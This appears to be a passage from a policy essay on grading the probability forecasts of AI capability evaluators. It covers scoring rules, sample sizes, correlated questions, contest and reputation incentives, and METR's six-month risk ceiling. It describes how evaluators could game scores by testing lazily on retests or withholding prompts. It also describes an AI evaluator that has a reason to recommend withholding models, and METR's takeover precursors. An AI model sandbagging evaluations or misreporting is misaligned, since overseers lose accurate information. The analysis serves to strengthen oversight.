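$$\text{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_k n_k(p_k-o_k)^2-\frac1N\sum_k n_k(o_k-\bar o)^2+\bar o(1-\bar o)$$

The first term is calibration error. The second measures how well the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Statisticians call it "resolution", but "separation" is a clearer name because "resolution" can also mean the settling of a question. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

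In the conclave, the forecaster who says 1% throughout has no calibration error and no separation, and scores 0.0099. The better-informed forecaster has a calibration error of 0.0005 but a separation of 0.0019, and scores 0.0085. An AI evaluator that knew that about 15% of past retests had shown a large gain could copy the first forecaster by saying 15% for every model. Its calibration would look excellent, but a regulator would learn nothing about which models need a closer look.

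Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can pass a calibration test without knowing the base rate. The forecaster repeatedly announces a probability and then learns the outcome. Using only the past record, the forecaster picks each new probability partly at random, so that earlier errors tend to cancel out. In the long run, calibration error shrinks towards zero whatever the events are, even if an opponent chooses them knowing the method but not the random draws. The method needs a long run of questions with feedback along the way, so it would not help an evaluator who submits forty forecasts in one sealed batch. The more practical worry is that an evaluator could pass by always stating the base rate.

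Good overall calibration can also hide errors that offset each other. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the abstract of a 2026 study of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The study found that events given a probability of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, but closer analysis found systematic over- or underestimation in some highly consequential areas. An evaluator could likewise underestimate future AI capabilities in biology, overestimate them in hacking, and look well calibrated on the two together. Organisers can check for this by reporting scores by subject, though each subject then has fewer questions.

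### How many questions it takes

Suppose one evaluator says 80% on every question, another says 50%, and the events happen 80% of the time. When an event happens, the first evaluator's Brier score is better by 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21. When an event does not happen, its score is worse by 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39. On average, the first evaluator scores better by 0.8 × 0.21 − 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.09 per question.

Luck moves that lead around. The two possible results are 0.60 apart, which gives a standard deviation of 0.60 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.24 per question. Over *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average is 0.24/√*n*. The expected lead equals two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously, when

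$$n=\left(\frac{2\times0.24}{0.09}\right)^2\approx 28$$

Whenever one evaluator states the true probability *q* and the other states *p*, the same steps under the Brier score give *n* = 16*q*(1 − *q*)/(*p* − *q*)². Halving the gap between *p* and *q* quadruples the number of questions needed.

| True chance | Forecasts compared | Score | Average lead | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
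| 80% | 80% and 50% | Brier | 0.09 | 0.24 | about 28 |
| 70% | 70% and 60% | Brier | 0.01 | 0.092 | about 340 |
| 1% | 1% and 0.1% | Brier | 0.000081 | 0.0018 | about 1,960 |
| 1% | 1% and 0.1% | Log | 0.0141 | 0.230 | about 1,070 |

For the last row, the 1% forecaster leads by ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303 when the event happens and trails by ln(0.999/0.99) = 0.00905 when it does not. The average lead is 0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.0141. The standard deviation is 2.312 × √(0.01 × 0.99) = 0.230, so *n* = (2 × 0.230/0.0141)², or about 1,070.

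These are minimums. With 28 questions, the 80% forecaster gets the better score about 96% of the time, but the lead exceeds two standard errors only about half the time. Getting a lead that large 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many questions.

A short record of rare-event forecasts will usually favour the evaluator who gives the lowest probabilities, even if they are too low. If forty independent events each have a 1% chance, there is a 67% chance that none will happen. In that case, an evaluator who said 0.1% for each event scores better under either rule than one who correctly said 1%. Proxy questions should therefore mostly concern events with a fair chance of going either way, even though the target questions do not.

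Witkowski and colleagues estimated how well 30 questions distinguish between real forecasters. From one year of Good Judgment Project data, they took 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, they drew two separate sets of 30 questions, and the same forecaster won both sets 71% of the time. If each set picks the better forecaster with probability *c*, the two sets agree with probability *c*² + (1 − *c*)², and setting this equal to 0.71 gives *c* ≈ 0.82. Thirty questions would therefore pick the wrong forecaster nearly one time in five. The error rate for AI evaluators could be higher or lower, depending on how much they differ in skill, which nobody has measured.

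### When many questions share one cause

The sample sizes above assume that each question provides separate evidence, but questions about AI capabilities often don't. If progress speeds up next year, models may pass thresholds in hacking, biology and software at about the same time. An evaluator who expected fast progress will then win on most of those questions by being right only about the pace of progress.

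If every pair of results has correlation *r*, the variance of the average over *n* questions is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the questions were independent. The record is then worth only as much as this number of independent questions:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 40 questions and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of questions is 40/8.8, or about 4.5. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 5. Strictly, for a comparison of two evaluators, *r* should be the correlation between their score differences on different questions. The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and organisers would have to estimate the real one from past rounds.

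Correlation between events can make even a terrible record hard to judge. The evaluator described earlier gave fifty events a 10% chance each, and twenty of them happened. At those probabilities, the expected number is 5. If the events are independent, the standard deviation is about 2.1, so twenty is about seven standard deviations too high. With a correlation of 0.2 between events, the standard deviation rises to about 7, and twenty is only just over two standard deviations too high. The evaluator could then plausibly say that one surprise caused most of the misses.

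Spreading questions over time helps more than adding questions. If organisers ask ten questions in each of four periods, and results in different periods are uncorrelated, each set of ten counts as 10/2.8, or about 3.6, independent questions, and all four sets count as about 14. Paleka and colleagues recommend separate periods for a similar reason. In their example, one presidential election affects dozens of political questions, so a forecaster who simply assumes that one candidate will win has a good chance of topping the ranking.

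Settling each question before asking the next also helps, because a forecaster can learn from each outcome. The errors of a forecaster who uses all the available information correctly are then uncorrelated. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) builds a statistical theory of scoring that uses this ordering of forecasts and outcomes. Most questions about AI stay open for months and overlap, so organisers can get only part of this benefit.

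Another remedy is to ask questions in which the shared cause mostly cancels out, such as "On which of these two tests will the next model improve more?" or "Which ten of these forty unsolved tasks will the outside team solve?" Faster progress raises all the scores but affects their order less. If organisers include near-duplicate questions, they can give each one less weight, as Metaculus does in its tournaments.

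### A close contest

It can take many questions to separate two good forecasters, as a Metaculus contest in summer 2026 shows. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional human forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. On a question that resolves "yes", the humans' score is 100 times the logarithm of their probability divided by the AI team's. A lead of 0.26 points therefore means that the humans typically gave the actual outcome about a quarter of one percent more probability than the AI team did, for example 60% instead of 59.84%.

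The *p*-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large in about 93 contests out of 100. This implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The contest would have needed about 600 times as many questions of the same kind for a 0.26-point lead to reach two standard errors. The previous round, in spring, compared the teams on 99 questions.

The contest is still informative, because its standard error implies that a lead of more than about seven points for either team is unlikely. Metaculus reported that in the second quarter of 2025, the humans led by 20 points over 93 questions, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 29. About a hundred varied questions are enough to detect a large difference in skill, and a regulator may not need to rank evaluators whose skill is closer than that.

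### Comparing many evaluators

With many evaluators, some will look skilled by luck. If twenty evaluators are no better than a baseline and each has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better, there is a 40% chance that at least one will.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, encountered this problem on a large scale with ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute had argued in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap between leading AI systems and elite human forecasters was closing. Dominus tested whether any of 527 entrants had beaten the prediction-market prices they saw before answering. After a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, 442 entrants did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

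Before the correction, an AI system called Cassi (*p* = 0.004) and the median forecast of a group of superforecasters (*p* = 0.017) looked better than the market. Dominus estimates that luck alone would have produced about two such results. He argues that it is fair to test these two without the correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison from the start, but less so for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had scored well on the same benchmark. Anyone testing an evaluator that tops a ranking should use new questions.

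The study also shows why a good score should be compared with a baseline. Of 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the market price available to them would have. For AI evaluators, the equivalent baseline might be the previous model's score or an extended trend line.

### When evaluators answer different questions

Raw scores are comparable only when all evaluators answer the same questions. Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.25 on events with a 50% chance and 0.09 on events with a 10% chance. An evaluator who mostly forecasts unlikely events will therefore look better than one who mostly forecasts toss-ups.

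Difficulty also affects how much each skill counts in an average. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the toss-ups averages 0.125. Another who knows only the base rate for the rare events, but scores 0.15 rather than 0.25 on the toss-ups, averages about 0.10 and wins. For catastrophic risk, the first forecaster's skill might well be more valuable, so organisers should report the two groups separately.

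The simplest adjustment is to compare two evaluators only on questions that both answered. If they share too few questions, organisers can subtract a baseline's score on each question from the evaluator's. On ForecastBench's market questions, the baseline is the market price on the day forecasts are due. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 questions and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score was −0.0173. Metaculus's Peer score instead compares each forecast with everyone else's on the same question. This needs no outside baseline, but a mediocre evaluator can look good among weak competitors.

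Adjusting the Brier score for difficulty made rankings more accurate in simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Dominus summarises. Rankings based on the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the unadjusted Brier score.

The adjustment isn't perfectly fair. Dominus found that when the market's error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's error rose by only about two thirds of a unit. Forecasters therefore tend to look better, relative to the market, on questions where the market's error is large. The difference between the most and least certain questions was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006, but the correction could matter more for AI evaluators who choose their own questions. A trend line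 will do worst when the trend breaks, so an evaluator who mostly answers questions about unusual new models may beat it fairly easily. Requiring every evaluator to answer the same set of, say, thirty questions would provide a check on the adjusted scores.

Organisers should also publish the plain difference in scores. ForecastBench converts its results to an index that depends on the average difficulty of all its questions so far. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 as that average changed, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024. A reader could easily have mistaken the drop for a loss of skill.

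### Grading before the outcome is known

All of these methods have to wait for outcomes. Proxy scoring rules, which Witkowski and colleagues introduced, replace the outcome with an estimate of its probability that is available immediately. (The "proxy" in the name is this estimate, which is different from a proxy question.) If the estimate is *e*, the score is (*p* − *e*)². Suppose the true probability is *q* and the estimate is on average too high by *b*. Then the expected score is

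$$E\big[(p-e)^2\big]=(p-q-b)^2+\mathrm{Var}(e)$$

Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting *q* + *b*. The rule rewards honesty only if *b* is zero, meaning that the estimate is right on average for every possible true probability. Individual estimates can be far off without weakening the incentive to report honestly.

The other forecasters are the obvious source of an estimate, as in the reciprocal scoring that Karger and colleagues proposed. Witkowski and colleagues took the average forecast *m* and moved it away from 50%, to *m*²/(*m*² + (1 − *m*)²), which turns 70% into about 84%. They did this because the average is too cautious when forecasters have different evidence. Their example is a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both kinds equally likely. If two people each privately toss it once and see heads, each correctly says there is a 68% chance of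 heads on the next toss, but someone who knew about both tosses would say 76%.

On the same Good Judgment data, proxy scores from 30 questions identified the better forecaster about 73% of the time, compared with 82% for scores based on actual outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy scores were slightly better, probably because they depend less on luck. So an organiser could use them to get an early impression of new evaluators.

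They are much less useful for catastrophic questions. The formula's exponent of 2 came from earlier seasons of the tournament, where people could compare forecasts with outcomes. The formula turns an average forecast of 5% into about 0.3%. Past outcomes can suggest whether an adjustment of that size is sensible for a geopolitical question, but there is no such record for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. As with reciprocal scoring, someone who is right when the group is wrong gets a worse score. If the estimate is 2% and an evaluator has good reason to believe 10%, forecasting 10% scores 0.0064, while forecasting 2% would score a perfect zero.

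### What scores cannot establish about extremes

Some warnings about AI concern the size of a disaster as well as its probability. Two evaluators might agree on how often AI-assisted cyberattacks will cost more than $10 million but disagree about whether the largest could cost $10 billion or $10 trillion. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that scores cannot settle some disagreements like this.

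Brehmer and Strokorb's result covers properties such as the extreme value index, which describes how slowly the probability of a loss falls as the loss gets larger. Very large losses may be practically impossible under one forecast and much more likely under another. Mixing a share λ of the second forecast into the first gives the mixture the second forecast's index, however small λ is, because almost all the probability of a sufficiently large loss comes from that share. But the expected score changes only gradually as λ grows, so the index can jump while the score hardly moves, and no scoring function can reliably reward the right index. Asking evaluators for the whole distribution does not solve the problem, because Brehmer and Strokorb also show that a proper scoring rule can fail to detect even arbitrarily large differences in tail behaviour.

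If λ is 1 in 100,000, the original forecast and the mixture differ by at most 0.001 percentage points on any question of the form "Will the loss exceed this amount?" If the true chance is 0.001%, and one evaluator forecasts that while another forecasts zero, then by the earlier formula it would take about 1.6 million independent questions to separate them under the Brier score. A good average score therefore cannot confirm an evaluator's theory of how bad the worst cases could get.

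The theorem still allows proper scoring for some questions about catastrophes. Abaluck's sample question about an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people has a yes-or-no answer, and the probability of "yes" is the average of a variable that is either 1 or 0. Brehmer and Strokorb use the average as their simplest example of something that a scoring function can assess. An evaluator who believes the chance is 0.5% gets the best expected Brier score by saying 0.5%. The obstacles to a useful grade are the long wait and the lack of comparable cases. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) likewise notes that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

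Organisers can still give more weight to large losses. According to scoringrules, a version of the CRPS lets them count only thresholds above a chosen amount, and it remains proper if they fix the weights beforehand. If they waited to see which events became disasters and scored only those, they would reward forecasters who always predicted disaster. The thresholds also have to be low enough that real losses sometimes cross them. A score for cyberattacks above $10 million might accumulate evidence within a few years, while one for attacks above $10 trillion would probably record only zeros.

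## How evaluators could game the scores, and what would limit it

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, provided they care only about their expected score and cannot affect the outcome. AI evaluators meet neither condition. They often run the tests that settle their forecasts, their warnings change what developers do, and they also care about their clients and reputations. Most of these problems have remedies, but some are expensive and one would be reckless.

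### Evaluators who settle their own forecasts

Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 30% chance that three more months of work would get a model above 60% on a hacking test, but reports 10%. If someone else then does that work properly, the evaluator's expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. An honest forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, so lying makes the expected score worse by 0.04. But if the same evaluator does the later work, it can make little effort, find no gain and score 0.01.

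A more careful cheat who had forecast a 10% chance of success would reduce the effort only until the chance fell to 10%. Over many models, about a tenth of the predicted successes would happen, and the evaluator's calibration would look perfect. An evaluator could also do the opposite, forecasting a large gain and then working unusually hard to produce it. That takes more effort and does less harm, because it uncovers real abilities.

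Even if outsiders settle the question, the evaluator can still bias the result by withholding information from them. It might not mention a prompt that it knows raises the model's score. Or it might privately get the model to 65%, report a first result of 42%, and confidently forecast that the outsiders will get it above 60%. Organisers can prevent much of this by making evaluators hand over all their test runs and software before forecasts close. The outside team should not see the forecasts.

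The outsiders also need an incentive to try hard. With a flat fee, they earn the same amount for a quick job as for a thorough one. Paying a bonus for every gain would encourage them to report dubious gains, so any bonus should depend on someone else reproducing the result. This arrangement costs money and requires the developer to give a second organisation access to the model.

*Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) studies a similar problem in a market where two traders can each influence the event they are betting on. Another approach is to design scores that make experts want to take only helpful actions, which *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) attributes to Shi and others. For evaluators, that might mean extra credit for each hidden ability they find. But they could earn that credit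 by overlooking abilities in the first test and "finding" them in the second, so outside settlement seems safer.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Suppose two evaluators forecast whether criminals will use a new model in a major cyberattack within a year. The first says 40% and the second says 5%. The developer responds to the 40% forecast by adding safeguards, and no attack happens. The first evaluator scores worse (0.16 against 0.0025), even though its warning may have prevented an attack.

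Organisers could instead ask for two forecasts, one assuming the safeguards are in place and one assuming they are not, and grade only the forecast whose condition comes true. Robin Hanson proposed something like this in 1999 for markets that advise on decisions. Chen and colleagues give an example in which this method rewards lying.

In their example, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. The company pays the expert for improving on the current forecast for whichever option it chooses. If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the expert didn't change the wind forecast. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert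 can expect to be paid for correcting the solar forecast. The payment scheme therefore rewards the expert for leading the company to the worse investment.

The expert can lie about wind safely because the company will never test that forecast. Othman and Sandholm had noticed this problem in 2010. Chen and colleagues prove that, to give experts in such a market a strict incentive to be honest, the decision-maker must leave every option some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts say. The decision-maker then uses a decision scoring rule, which takes account of how likely the chosen option was:

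$$\text{decision score}=\frac{\text{ordinary proper score}}{\text{probability of choosing that option}}$$

If an option had a 5% chance of being chosen and is chosen, the forecast about it counts twenty times. On average, every forecast then counts as much as it would if the decision-maker could try all the options.

This is unacceptable for a dangerous release, because a regulator who thought a model could help someone start a pandemic would still have to release it, perhaps one time in a hundred, to keep the forecasters honest. The theory allows the chance to be as small as the regulator likes, but that doesn't help much. At one in a million, the forecast would almost certainly never be tested, and if it were, its score would be multiplied by a million.

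*Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, shows that a decision-maker who always follows an expert's recommendation can reward honesty about how good the recommended option is on average, but not about the probabilities of particular outcomes. If the expert's pay depends on a Brier score for those probabilities, the expert will prefer options that are easy to predict. In the paper's example, the best option has several equally likely outcomes and a bad option has one certain outcome, so the expert recommends the bad one. An AI evaluator scored this way would have a reason to recommend withholding models, because a model that nobody can use is very unlikely to cause an incident.

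One proposal is to give the expert a stake in the result, like shares in a company. This would be hard to apply to catastrophes, since no evaluator could pay a meaningful share of the losses.

### A random second examination

Randomness is much less troubling when it decides which models get a second examination, because no model has to be released. Forecasts of what the second team will find also avoid most of the problem with warnings, as long as the organisers keep a copy of the exact model. Even if a warning leads the developer to add safeguards to its public product, the stored copy's capabilities stay the same.

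If every model has a 10% chance of re-examination, each score from a re-examined model counts ten times and the other models count zero. When the chances are all equal, this changes no rankings. It matters when a regulator wants to look more often at models that seem dangerous. Suppose the regulator re-examines half of the models for which the evaluator forecasts at least a 20% chance of a large gain, and 10% of the rest. The evaluator from the earlier example, who believes 30%, can report that or say 10%:

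| Forecast | Chance of re-examination | Expected Brier score if re-examined | Expected penalty without weighting | Expected penalty with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 50% | 0.21 | 0.105 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

Without the weighting, the evaluator does better by giving the low forecast, because that forecast probably won't be checked. Dividing the score by the chance of re-examination makes honesty the better choice again. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If every question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

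The weighting makes scores depend more on luck. A 10% forecast that comes true now adds 8.1 points instead of 0.81. If 10% is the correct probability, the standard deviation rises from 0.24 to about 0.81 per model, so the organisers need about eleven times as many models for the same precision, mostly because they re-examine only a tenth of them. Re-examining ten models out of 100 provides roughly as much evidence about the evaluator as re-examining every model in a set of nine, but the evaluator has to take all 100 forecasts seriously.

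Neither the evaluator nor the developer can have a veto over which models are drawn. Otherwise, the models that most need a second look will tend to be unavailable.

### Choosing easy questions

An evaluator with an average Brier score of 0.20 on ten hard questions can improve its score without learning anything by adding forty questions like "Will this two-year-old model solve a task that no current model can solve?" and forecasting 1% on each. If none of these events happens, the average falls to 0.04.

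Subtracting a baseline's score removes most of this advantage, but evaluators can then look for questions on which the baseline is out of date. For example, a trend line fitted to published results doesn't include a result an evaluator saw at a developer's office last week. Beating the trend line on a question about that result shows good access, which has some value, but is weak evidence of good judgment.

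A better remedy is a required set of questions, written by people who are not making forecasts themselves, with one closing time for everyone. If an evaluator skips a question, the organisers can enter the baseline's forecast for it, so that skipping earns no credit and the average still covers the whole set. But specialists would then have to answer questions outside their field, and a biosecurity group might reasonably object to being judged on hacking tests. Separate sets for each subject would avoid this problem, but each set would be smaller and its scores noisier.

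Evaluators can also publish selectively. An organisation could have five teams make forecasts and advertise only the most successful team's results. Organisers should therefore register every forecast in advance and report one record for each organisation.

### Competing for first place

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows how a prize for the best score changes what forecasters want to report. Suppose two evaluators compete on a single question. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening and expects the second to report 90%. If the first reports 80%, it wins only if the event doesn't happen, so it expects a 20% chance of winning. Reporting 91% instead raises that chance to 80%, because it then wins whenever the event happens. The exaggeration makes its expected Brier score worse by only 0.0121 and makes winning four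 times as likely.

People do this in real contests. Andrew Landgraf, who created the winning model in a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, told the organisers that he had modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games. He then looked for the entry with the best chance of winning a prize. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest who also chose answers to maximise the chance of winning, even though this made individual answers less accurate.

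When many questions share a cause, such as the pace of AI progress, the easiest way to gamble is to bet on that cause. An evaluator who assumes very fast progress in every forecast will rank near the top or bottom, while one who allows for both fast and slow progress will probably finish in the middle. Spreading the questions over separate periods, with new forecasts for each, makes such a bet less likely to succeed.

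Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give a strict incentive for honesty if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. Such a contest has a limited number of possible results but forecasters can report infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to a forecast will make no difference to who wins. Their solution is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With *n* forecasters, and *R* equal to one minus the Brier score, forecaster *i* wins with probability

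$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac1n+\frac1n\left(R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j\right)$$

In the example with two evaluators, the one who believes 80% now has a 50.5% chance of winning by saying 80% and a 49.9% chance by saying 91%. Honesty is only slightly better, and the prize goes almost at random. With ten evaluators, even a perfect forecaster competing against nine hopeless ones would have only a 20% chance of winning.

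A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the most accurate forecaster will almost certainly win. But this version guarantees honest forecasts only if forecasters think the questions are unrelated, and questions about AI progress rarely are. Under mild technical conditions, contests of this kind that guarantee honest forecasts also cannot rank forecasters by the log score, which is more useful for rare events.

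For AI evaluators, it seems simpler not to name a winner, since a regulator doesn't need to know who came first. The regulator could publish every evaluator's score with its margin of error and group evaluators whose scores are too close to distinguish with the available data.

### Protecting a reputation

Evaluators will still care what people think of them. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006) shows that this concern can distort forecasts even when there is no prize and the forecaster has no stake in the decision.

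Suppose everyone expects the next model to solve 50 tasks on a test. An evaluator has private evidence that points to 70 and is about as reliable as the general view, so the honest forecast is 60. An audience that assumes the forecast is honest can infer from it that the private evidence pointed to 70. But the evaluator expects the result to be about 60, so evidence pointing to 60 would look more impressive afterwards. The evaluator therefore announces 55 to give the impression of having had such evidence.

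A desire to look well informed therefore pulls forecasts toward what everyone already believes. Keeping the forecasts sealed doesn't prevent this, because an evaluator can know the general view without seeing rivals' forecasts. A sensible audience will eventually stop taking the forecasts at face value. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) describes a case in which forecasters can then credibly communicate whether their evidence is above or below the general view, but not by how much. An AI evaluator with strong evidence of danger would then be unable to credibly communicate how strong it is, which is the most important part of the message.

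Contests have the opposite effect. If many forecasters compete for attention, one who is right about a surprising result shares the credit with few others, so each forecaster gives extra weight to private evidence. In the example, the evaluator would announce more than 60. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two incentives and find that forecasters are honest only if the incentives cancel exactly.

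Studies of economic forecasters suggest that both happen in practice. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, research from around the time of their paper found that high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low, as their contest theory predicts. *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (1995) found that forecasters made more radical and less accurate forecasts as they became older and more established. If AI evaluation works similarly, an established evaluator's boldest forecasts deserve some extra scepticism.

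Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the reputational theory in a laboratory. Participants were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, and when the people judging them assumed they always told the truth. The effect of uncertainty is mildly encouraging for questions about new models, where there is often no strong consensus.

Announcing a fixed scoring formula in advance should help, because evaluators would know that at least one audience will judge the stated probability without guessing at the evidence behind it. Organisers could also ask the same evaluators for anonymous forecasts and compare them with the signed ones. A consistent gap would suggest that reputation affects what evaluators say publicly, although anonymous forecasts cannot earn anyone a track record.

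### Pleasing the client

A developer that pays for an evaluation may prefer to hear that the risk is low. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) analyses experts who have a stake in the decision their forecast will influence, and concludes that they have a clear incentive to misreport unless a suitable scoring rule offsets it. It is easy to underestimate how much a good score would have to be worth to an evaluator to outweigh that incentive.

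Let *q* be the evaluator's real belief and *p* the forecast it reports. Suppose each point of Brier score is worth *w* dollars, and lowering the forecast from 100% to 0% would bring in *B* dollars of extra business, with smaller reductions bringing in proportionally less. The evaluator then chooses *p* to minimise *w*(*p* − *q*)² + *Bp*, which gives

$$q-p=\frac{B}{2w}$$

unless this would take the forecast below zero. Suppose that reporting 10% instead of 30% makes the evaluator five percentage points more likely to win a $500,000 contract. The lower forecast is then worth $25,000, which makes *B* $125,000. If a Brier point is worth $10,000, the evaluator does best by reporting 0%. Keeping the understatement to one percentage point would require a Brier point to be worth $6.25 million, on every question.

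A modest bonus for accuracy will therefore not outweigh a client's preferences. Small understatements are especially hard to deter, because the penalty grows with the square of the error while the benefit may grow linearly. One solution in the research, according to Chen and colleagues, is to compensate experts for whatever they lose when the decision goes against their interests. A regulator would then have to know how much business an evaluator expected to lose, and might have to pay a great deal.

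Reducing *B* is probably cheaper. Developers could pay into a common fund, which a regulator could use to hire evaluators and assign them to models. Evaluators could also avoid depending on clients by raising donations. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) asked for donations and estimated that each of METR's three main workstreams could use around $5 million for 2026. METR's staff also contributed to AEF-1, a standard covering the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. But an evaluator that takes no money from developers still needs their models, and a developer can punish an unwelcome forecast by refusing access next time. Access rights that don't depend on the developer's goodwill would matter as much as the source of funding.

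### Paying for careful work

Even an independent evaluator may cut corners if careful testing takes a lot of work and checks are rare. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies this problem using the example of students who grade each other's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or just glance at its length and grammar, and the teacher can check only some of the grades.

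One option is to reward students for agreeing with each other. This can work if everyone reads carefully, but students can also agree by all giving high grades to long essays. Gao and colleagues compare this with a simpler scheme. With some probability, a teaching assistant also grades the essay and the student's reward depends on how well the two grades match. Otherwise the student gets a fixed reward. The lowest checking rate that makes careful work worthwhile is

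$$p_{\min}=\frac{\text{extra cost of careful work}}{\text{expected reward if careful and checked}-\text{expected reward if careless and checked}}$$

Suppose a thorough evaluation of an AI model costs $20,000 more than a superficial one, and thorough work earns an average of $100,000 more when someone checks it. The organisers then have to check at least 20% of evaluations for the expected reward to cover the extra cost. If they can check only 10%, the difference in reward has to be at least $200,000.

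Gao and colleagues prove that, for a large group of schemes that add rewards for agreement, making careful honesty the best arrangement for everyone takes at least as much checking as it does under the scheme with fixed rewards. If everyone else is taking the same shortcut, a student who reads carefully gives up the reward for agreement, so the checks have to make up for that loss as well as the effort of reading carefully.

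AI evaluators can take shortcuts, such as reading the developer's published test results or assuming that the new model is slightly better than the last one. Two evaluators who do this will agree closely without having tested much. This is a reason to be wary of reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasts by their agreement with other forecasters. Organisers would do better to spend their money on a few thorough re-examinations.

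The result assumes that the rewards cost the organisers nothing, which is roughly true of course marks but not of payments to evaluators. It also helps organisers to know what careful work costs the evaluators. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, point out that when the organiser never learns the experts' costs, it is hard to encourage them to gather useful information without overpaying them.

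### What the scores are used for

The lowest-stakes use of the scores is to publish them, so readers can use an evaluator's record to decide how seriously to take its next verdict. Evaluators would still care about their reputations, but a single question is unlikely to be worth cheating on.

A regulator could go further and give more weight to the opinions of evaluators with better records. Marinovic and colleagues cite 1989 work by Bayarri and DeGroot, who found that experts may then choose forecasts to increase their future weight instead of stating what they believe. Removing an expert with a low calibration score can also make the combined forecast worse, according to TU Delft's course page *3.8.4 Combined score of the Decision Maker (2)*. An evaluator with a mediocre record might be the only one who tests for a particular danger.

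Accreditation creates a pass mark, which can encourage evaluators to exaggerate their forecasts. Suppose an evaluator needs a Brier score of 0.04 or lower on its last question to keep its accreditation, and believes the event has a 60% chance. An honest forecast will score 0.16 or 0.36, so the evaluator will fail either way. A forecast of 80% gives it a 60% chance of passing. Regulators can reduce this incentive by using a rolling average over several years and withdrawing accreditation only from evaluators who do clearly worse than a simple baseline.

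Paying every evaluator according to its score avoids both the pass mark and the contest, and proper scoring rules suit this use best. But larger payments make some kinds of cheating less attractive and others more so. At $6.25 million per Brier point, evaluators would have little reason to shade their forecasts for a client, but the evaluator in the first example, who could turn an expected score of 0.25 into 0.01 by testing lazily, would gain $1.5 million from a single question. At $10,000 per point, the gain would be $2,400. A regulator should therefore attach large payments to scores only after publishing them for a few years, and only if people with no stake in the results choose the questions, run the draw and settle the forecasts.

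## How accurate forecasts of AI capabilities have been

Evaluators have published few capability forecasts that anyone can grade. One of the clearest comes from METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. METR concluded that further development at OpenAI would pose low risk over the next six months if trends held. It also published the extrapolation behind that conclusion, so both can now be compared with what happened.

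### METR's six-month ceiling

METR looked at two dangers that it considers precursors of an AI takeover. One is AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other is AI that can acquire and keep the resources it needs to run without humans. To judge whether either could arrive within six months, METR estimated the longest time horizon that OpenAI's models could plausibly reach and asked whether a model at that level would be dangerous.

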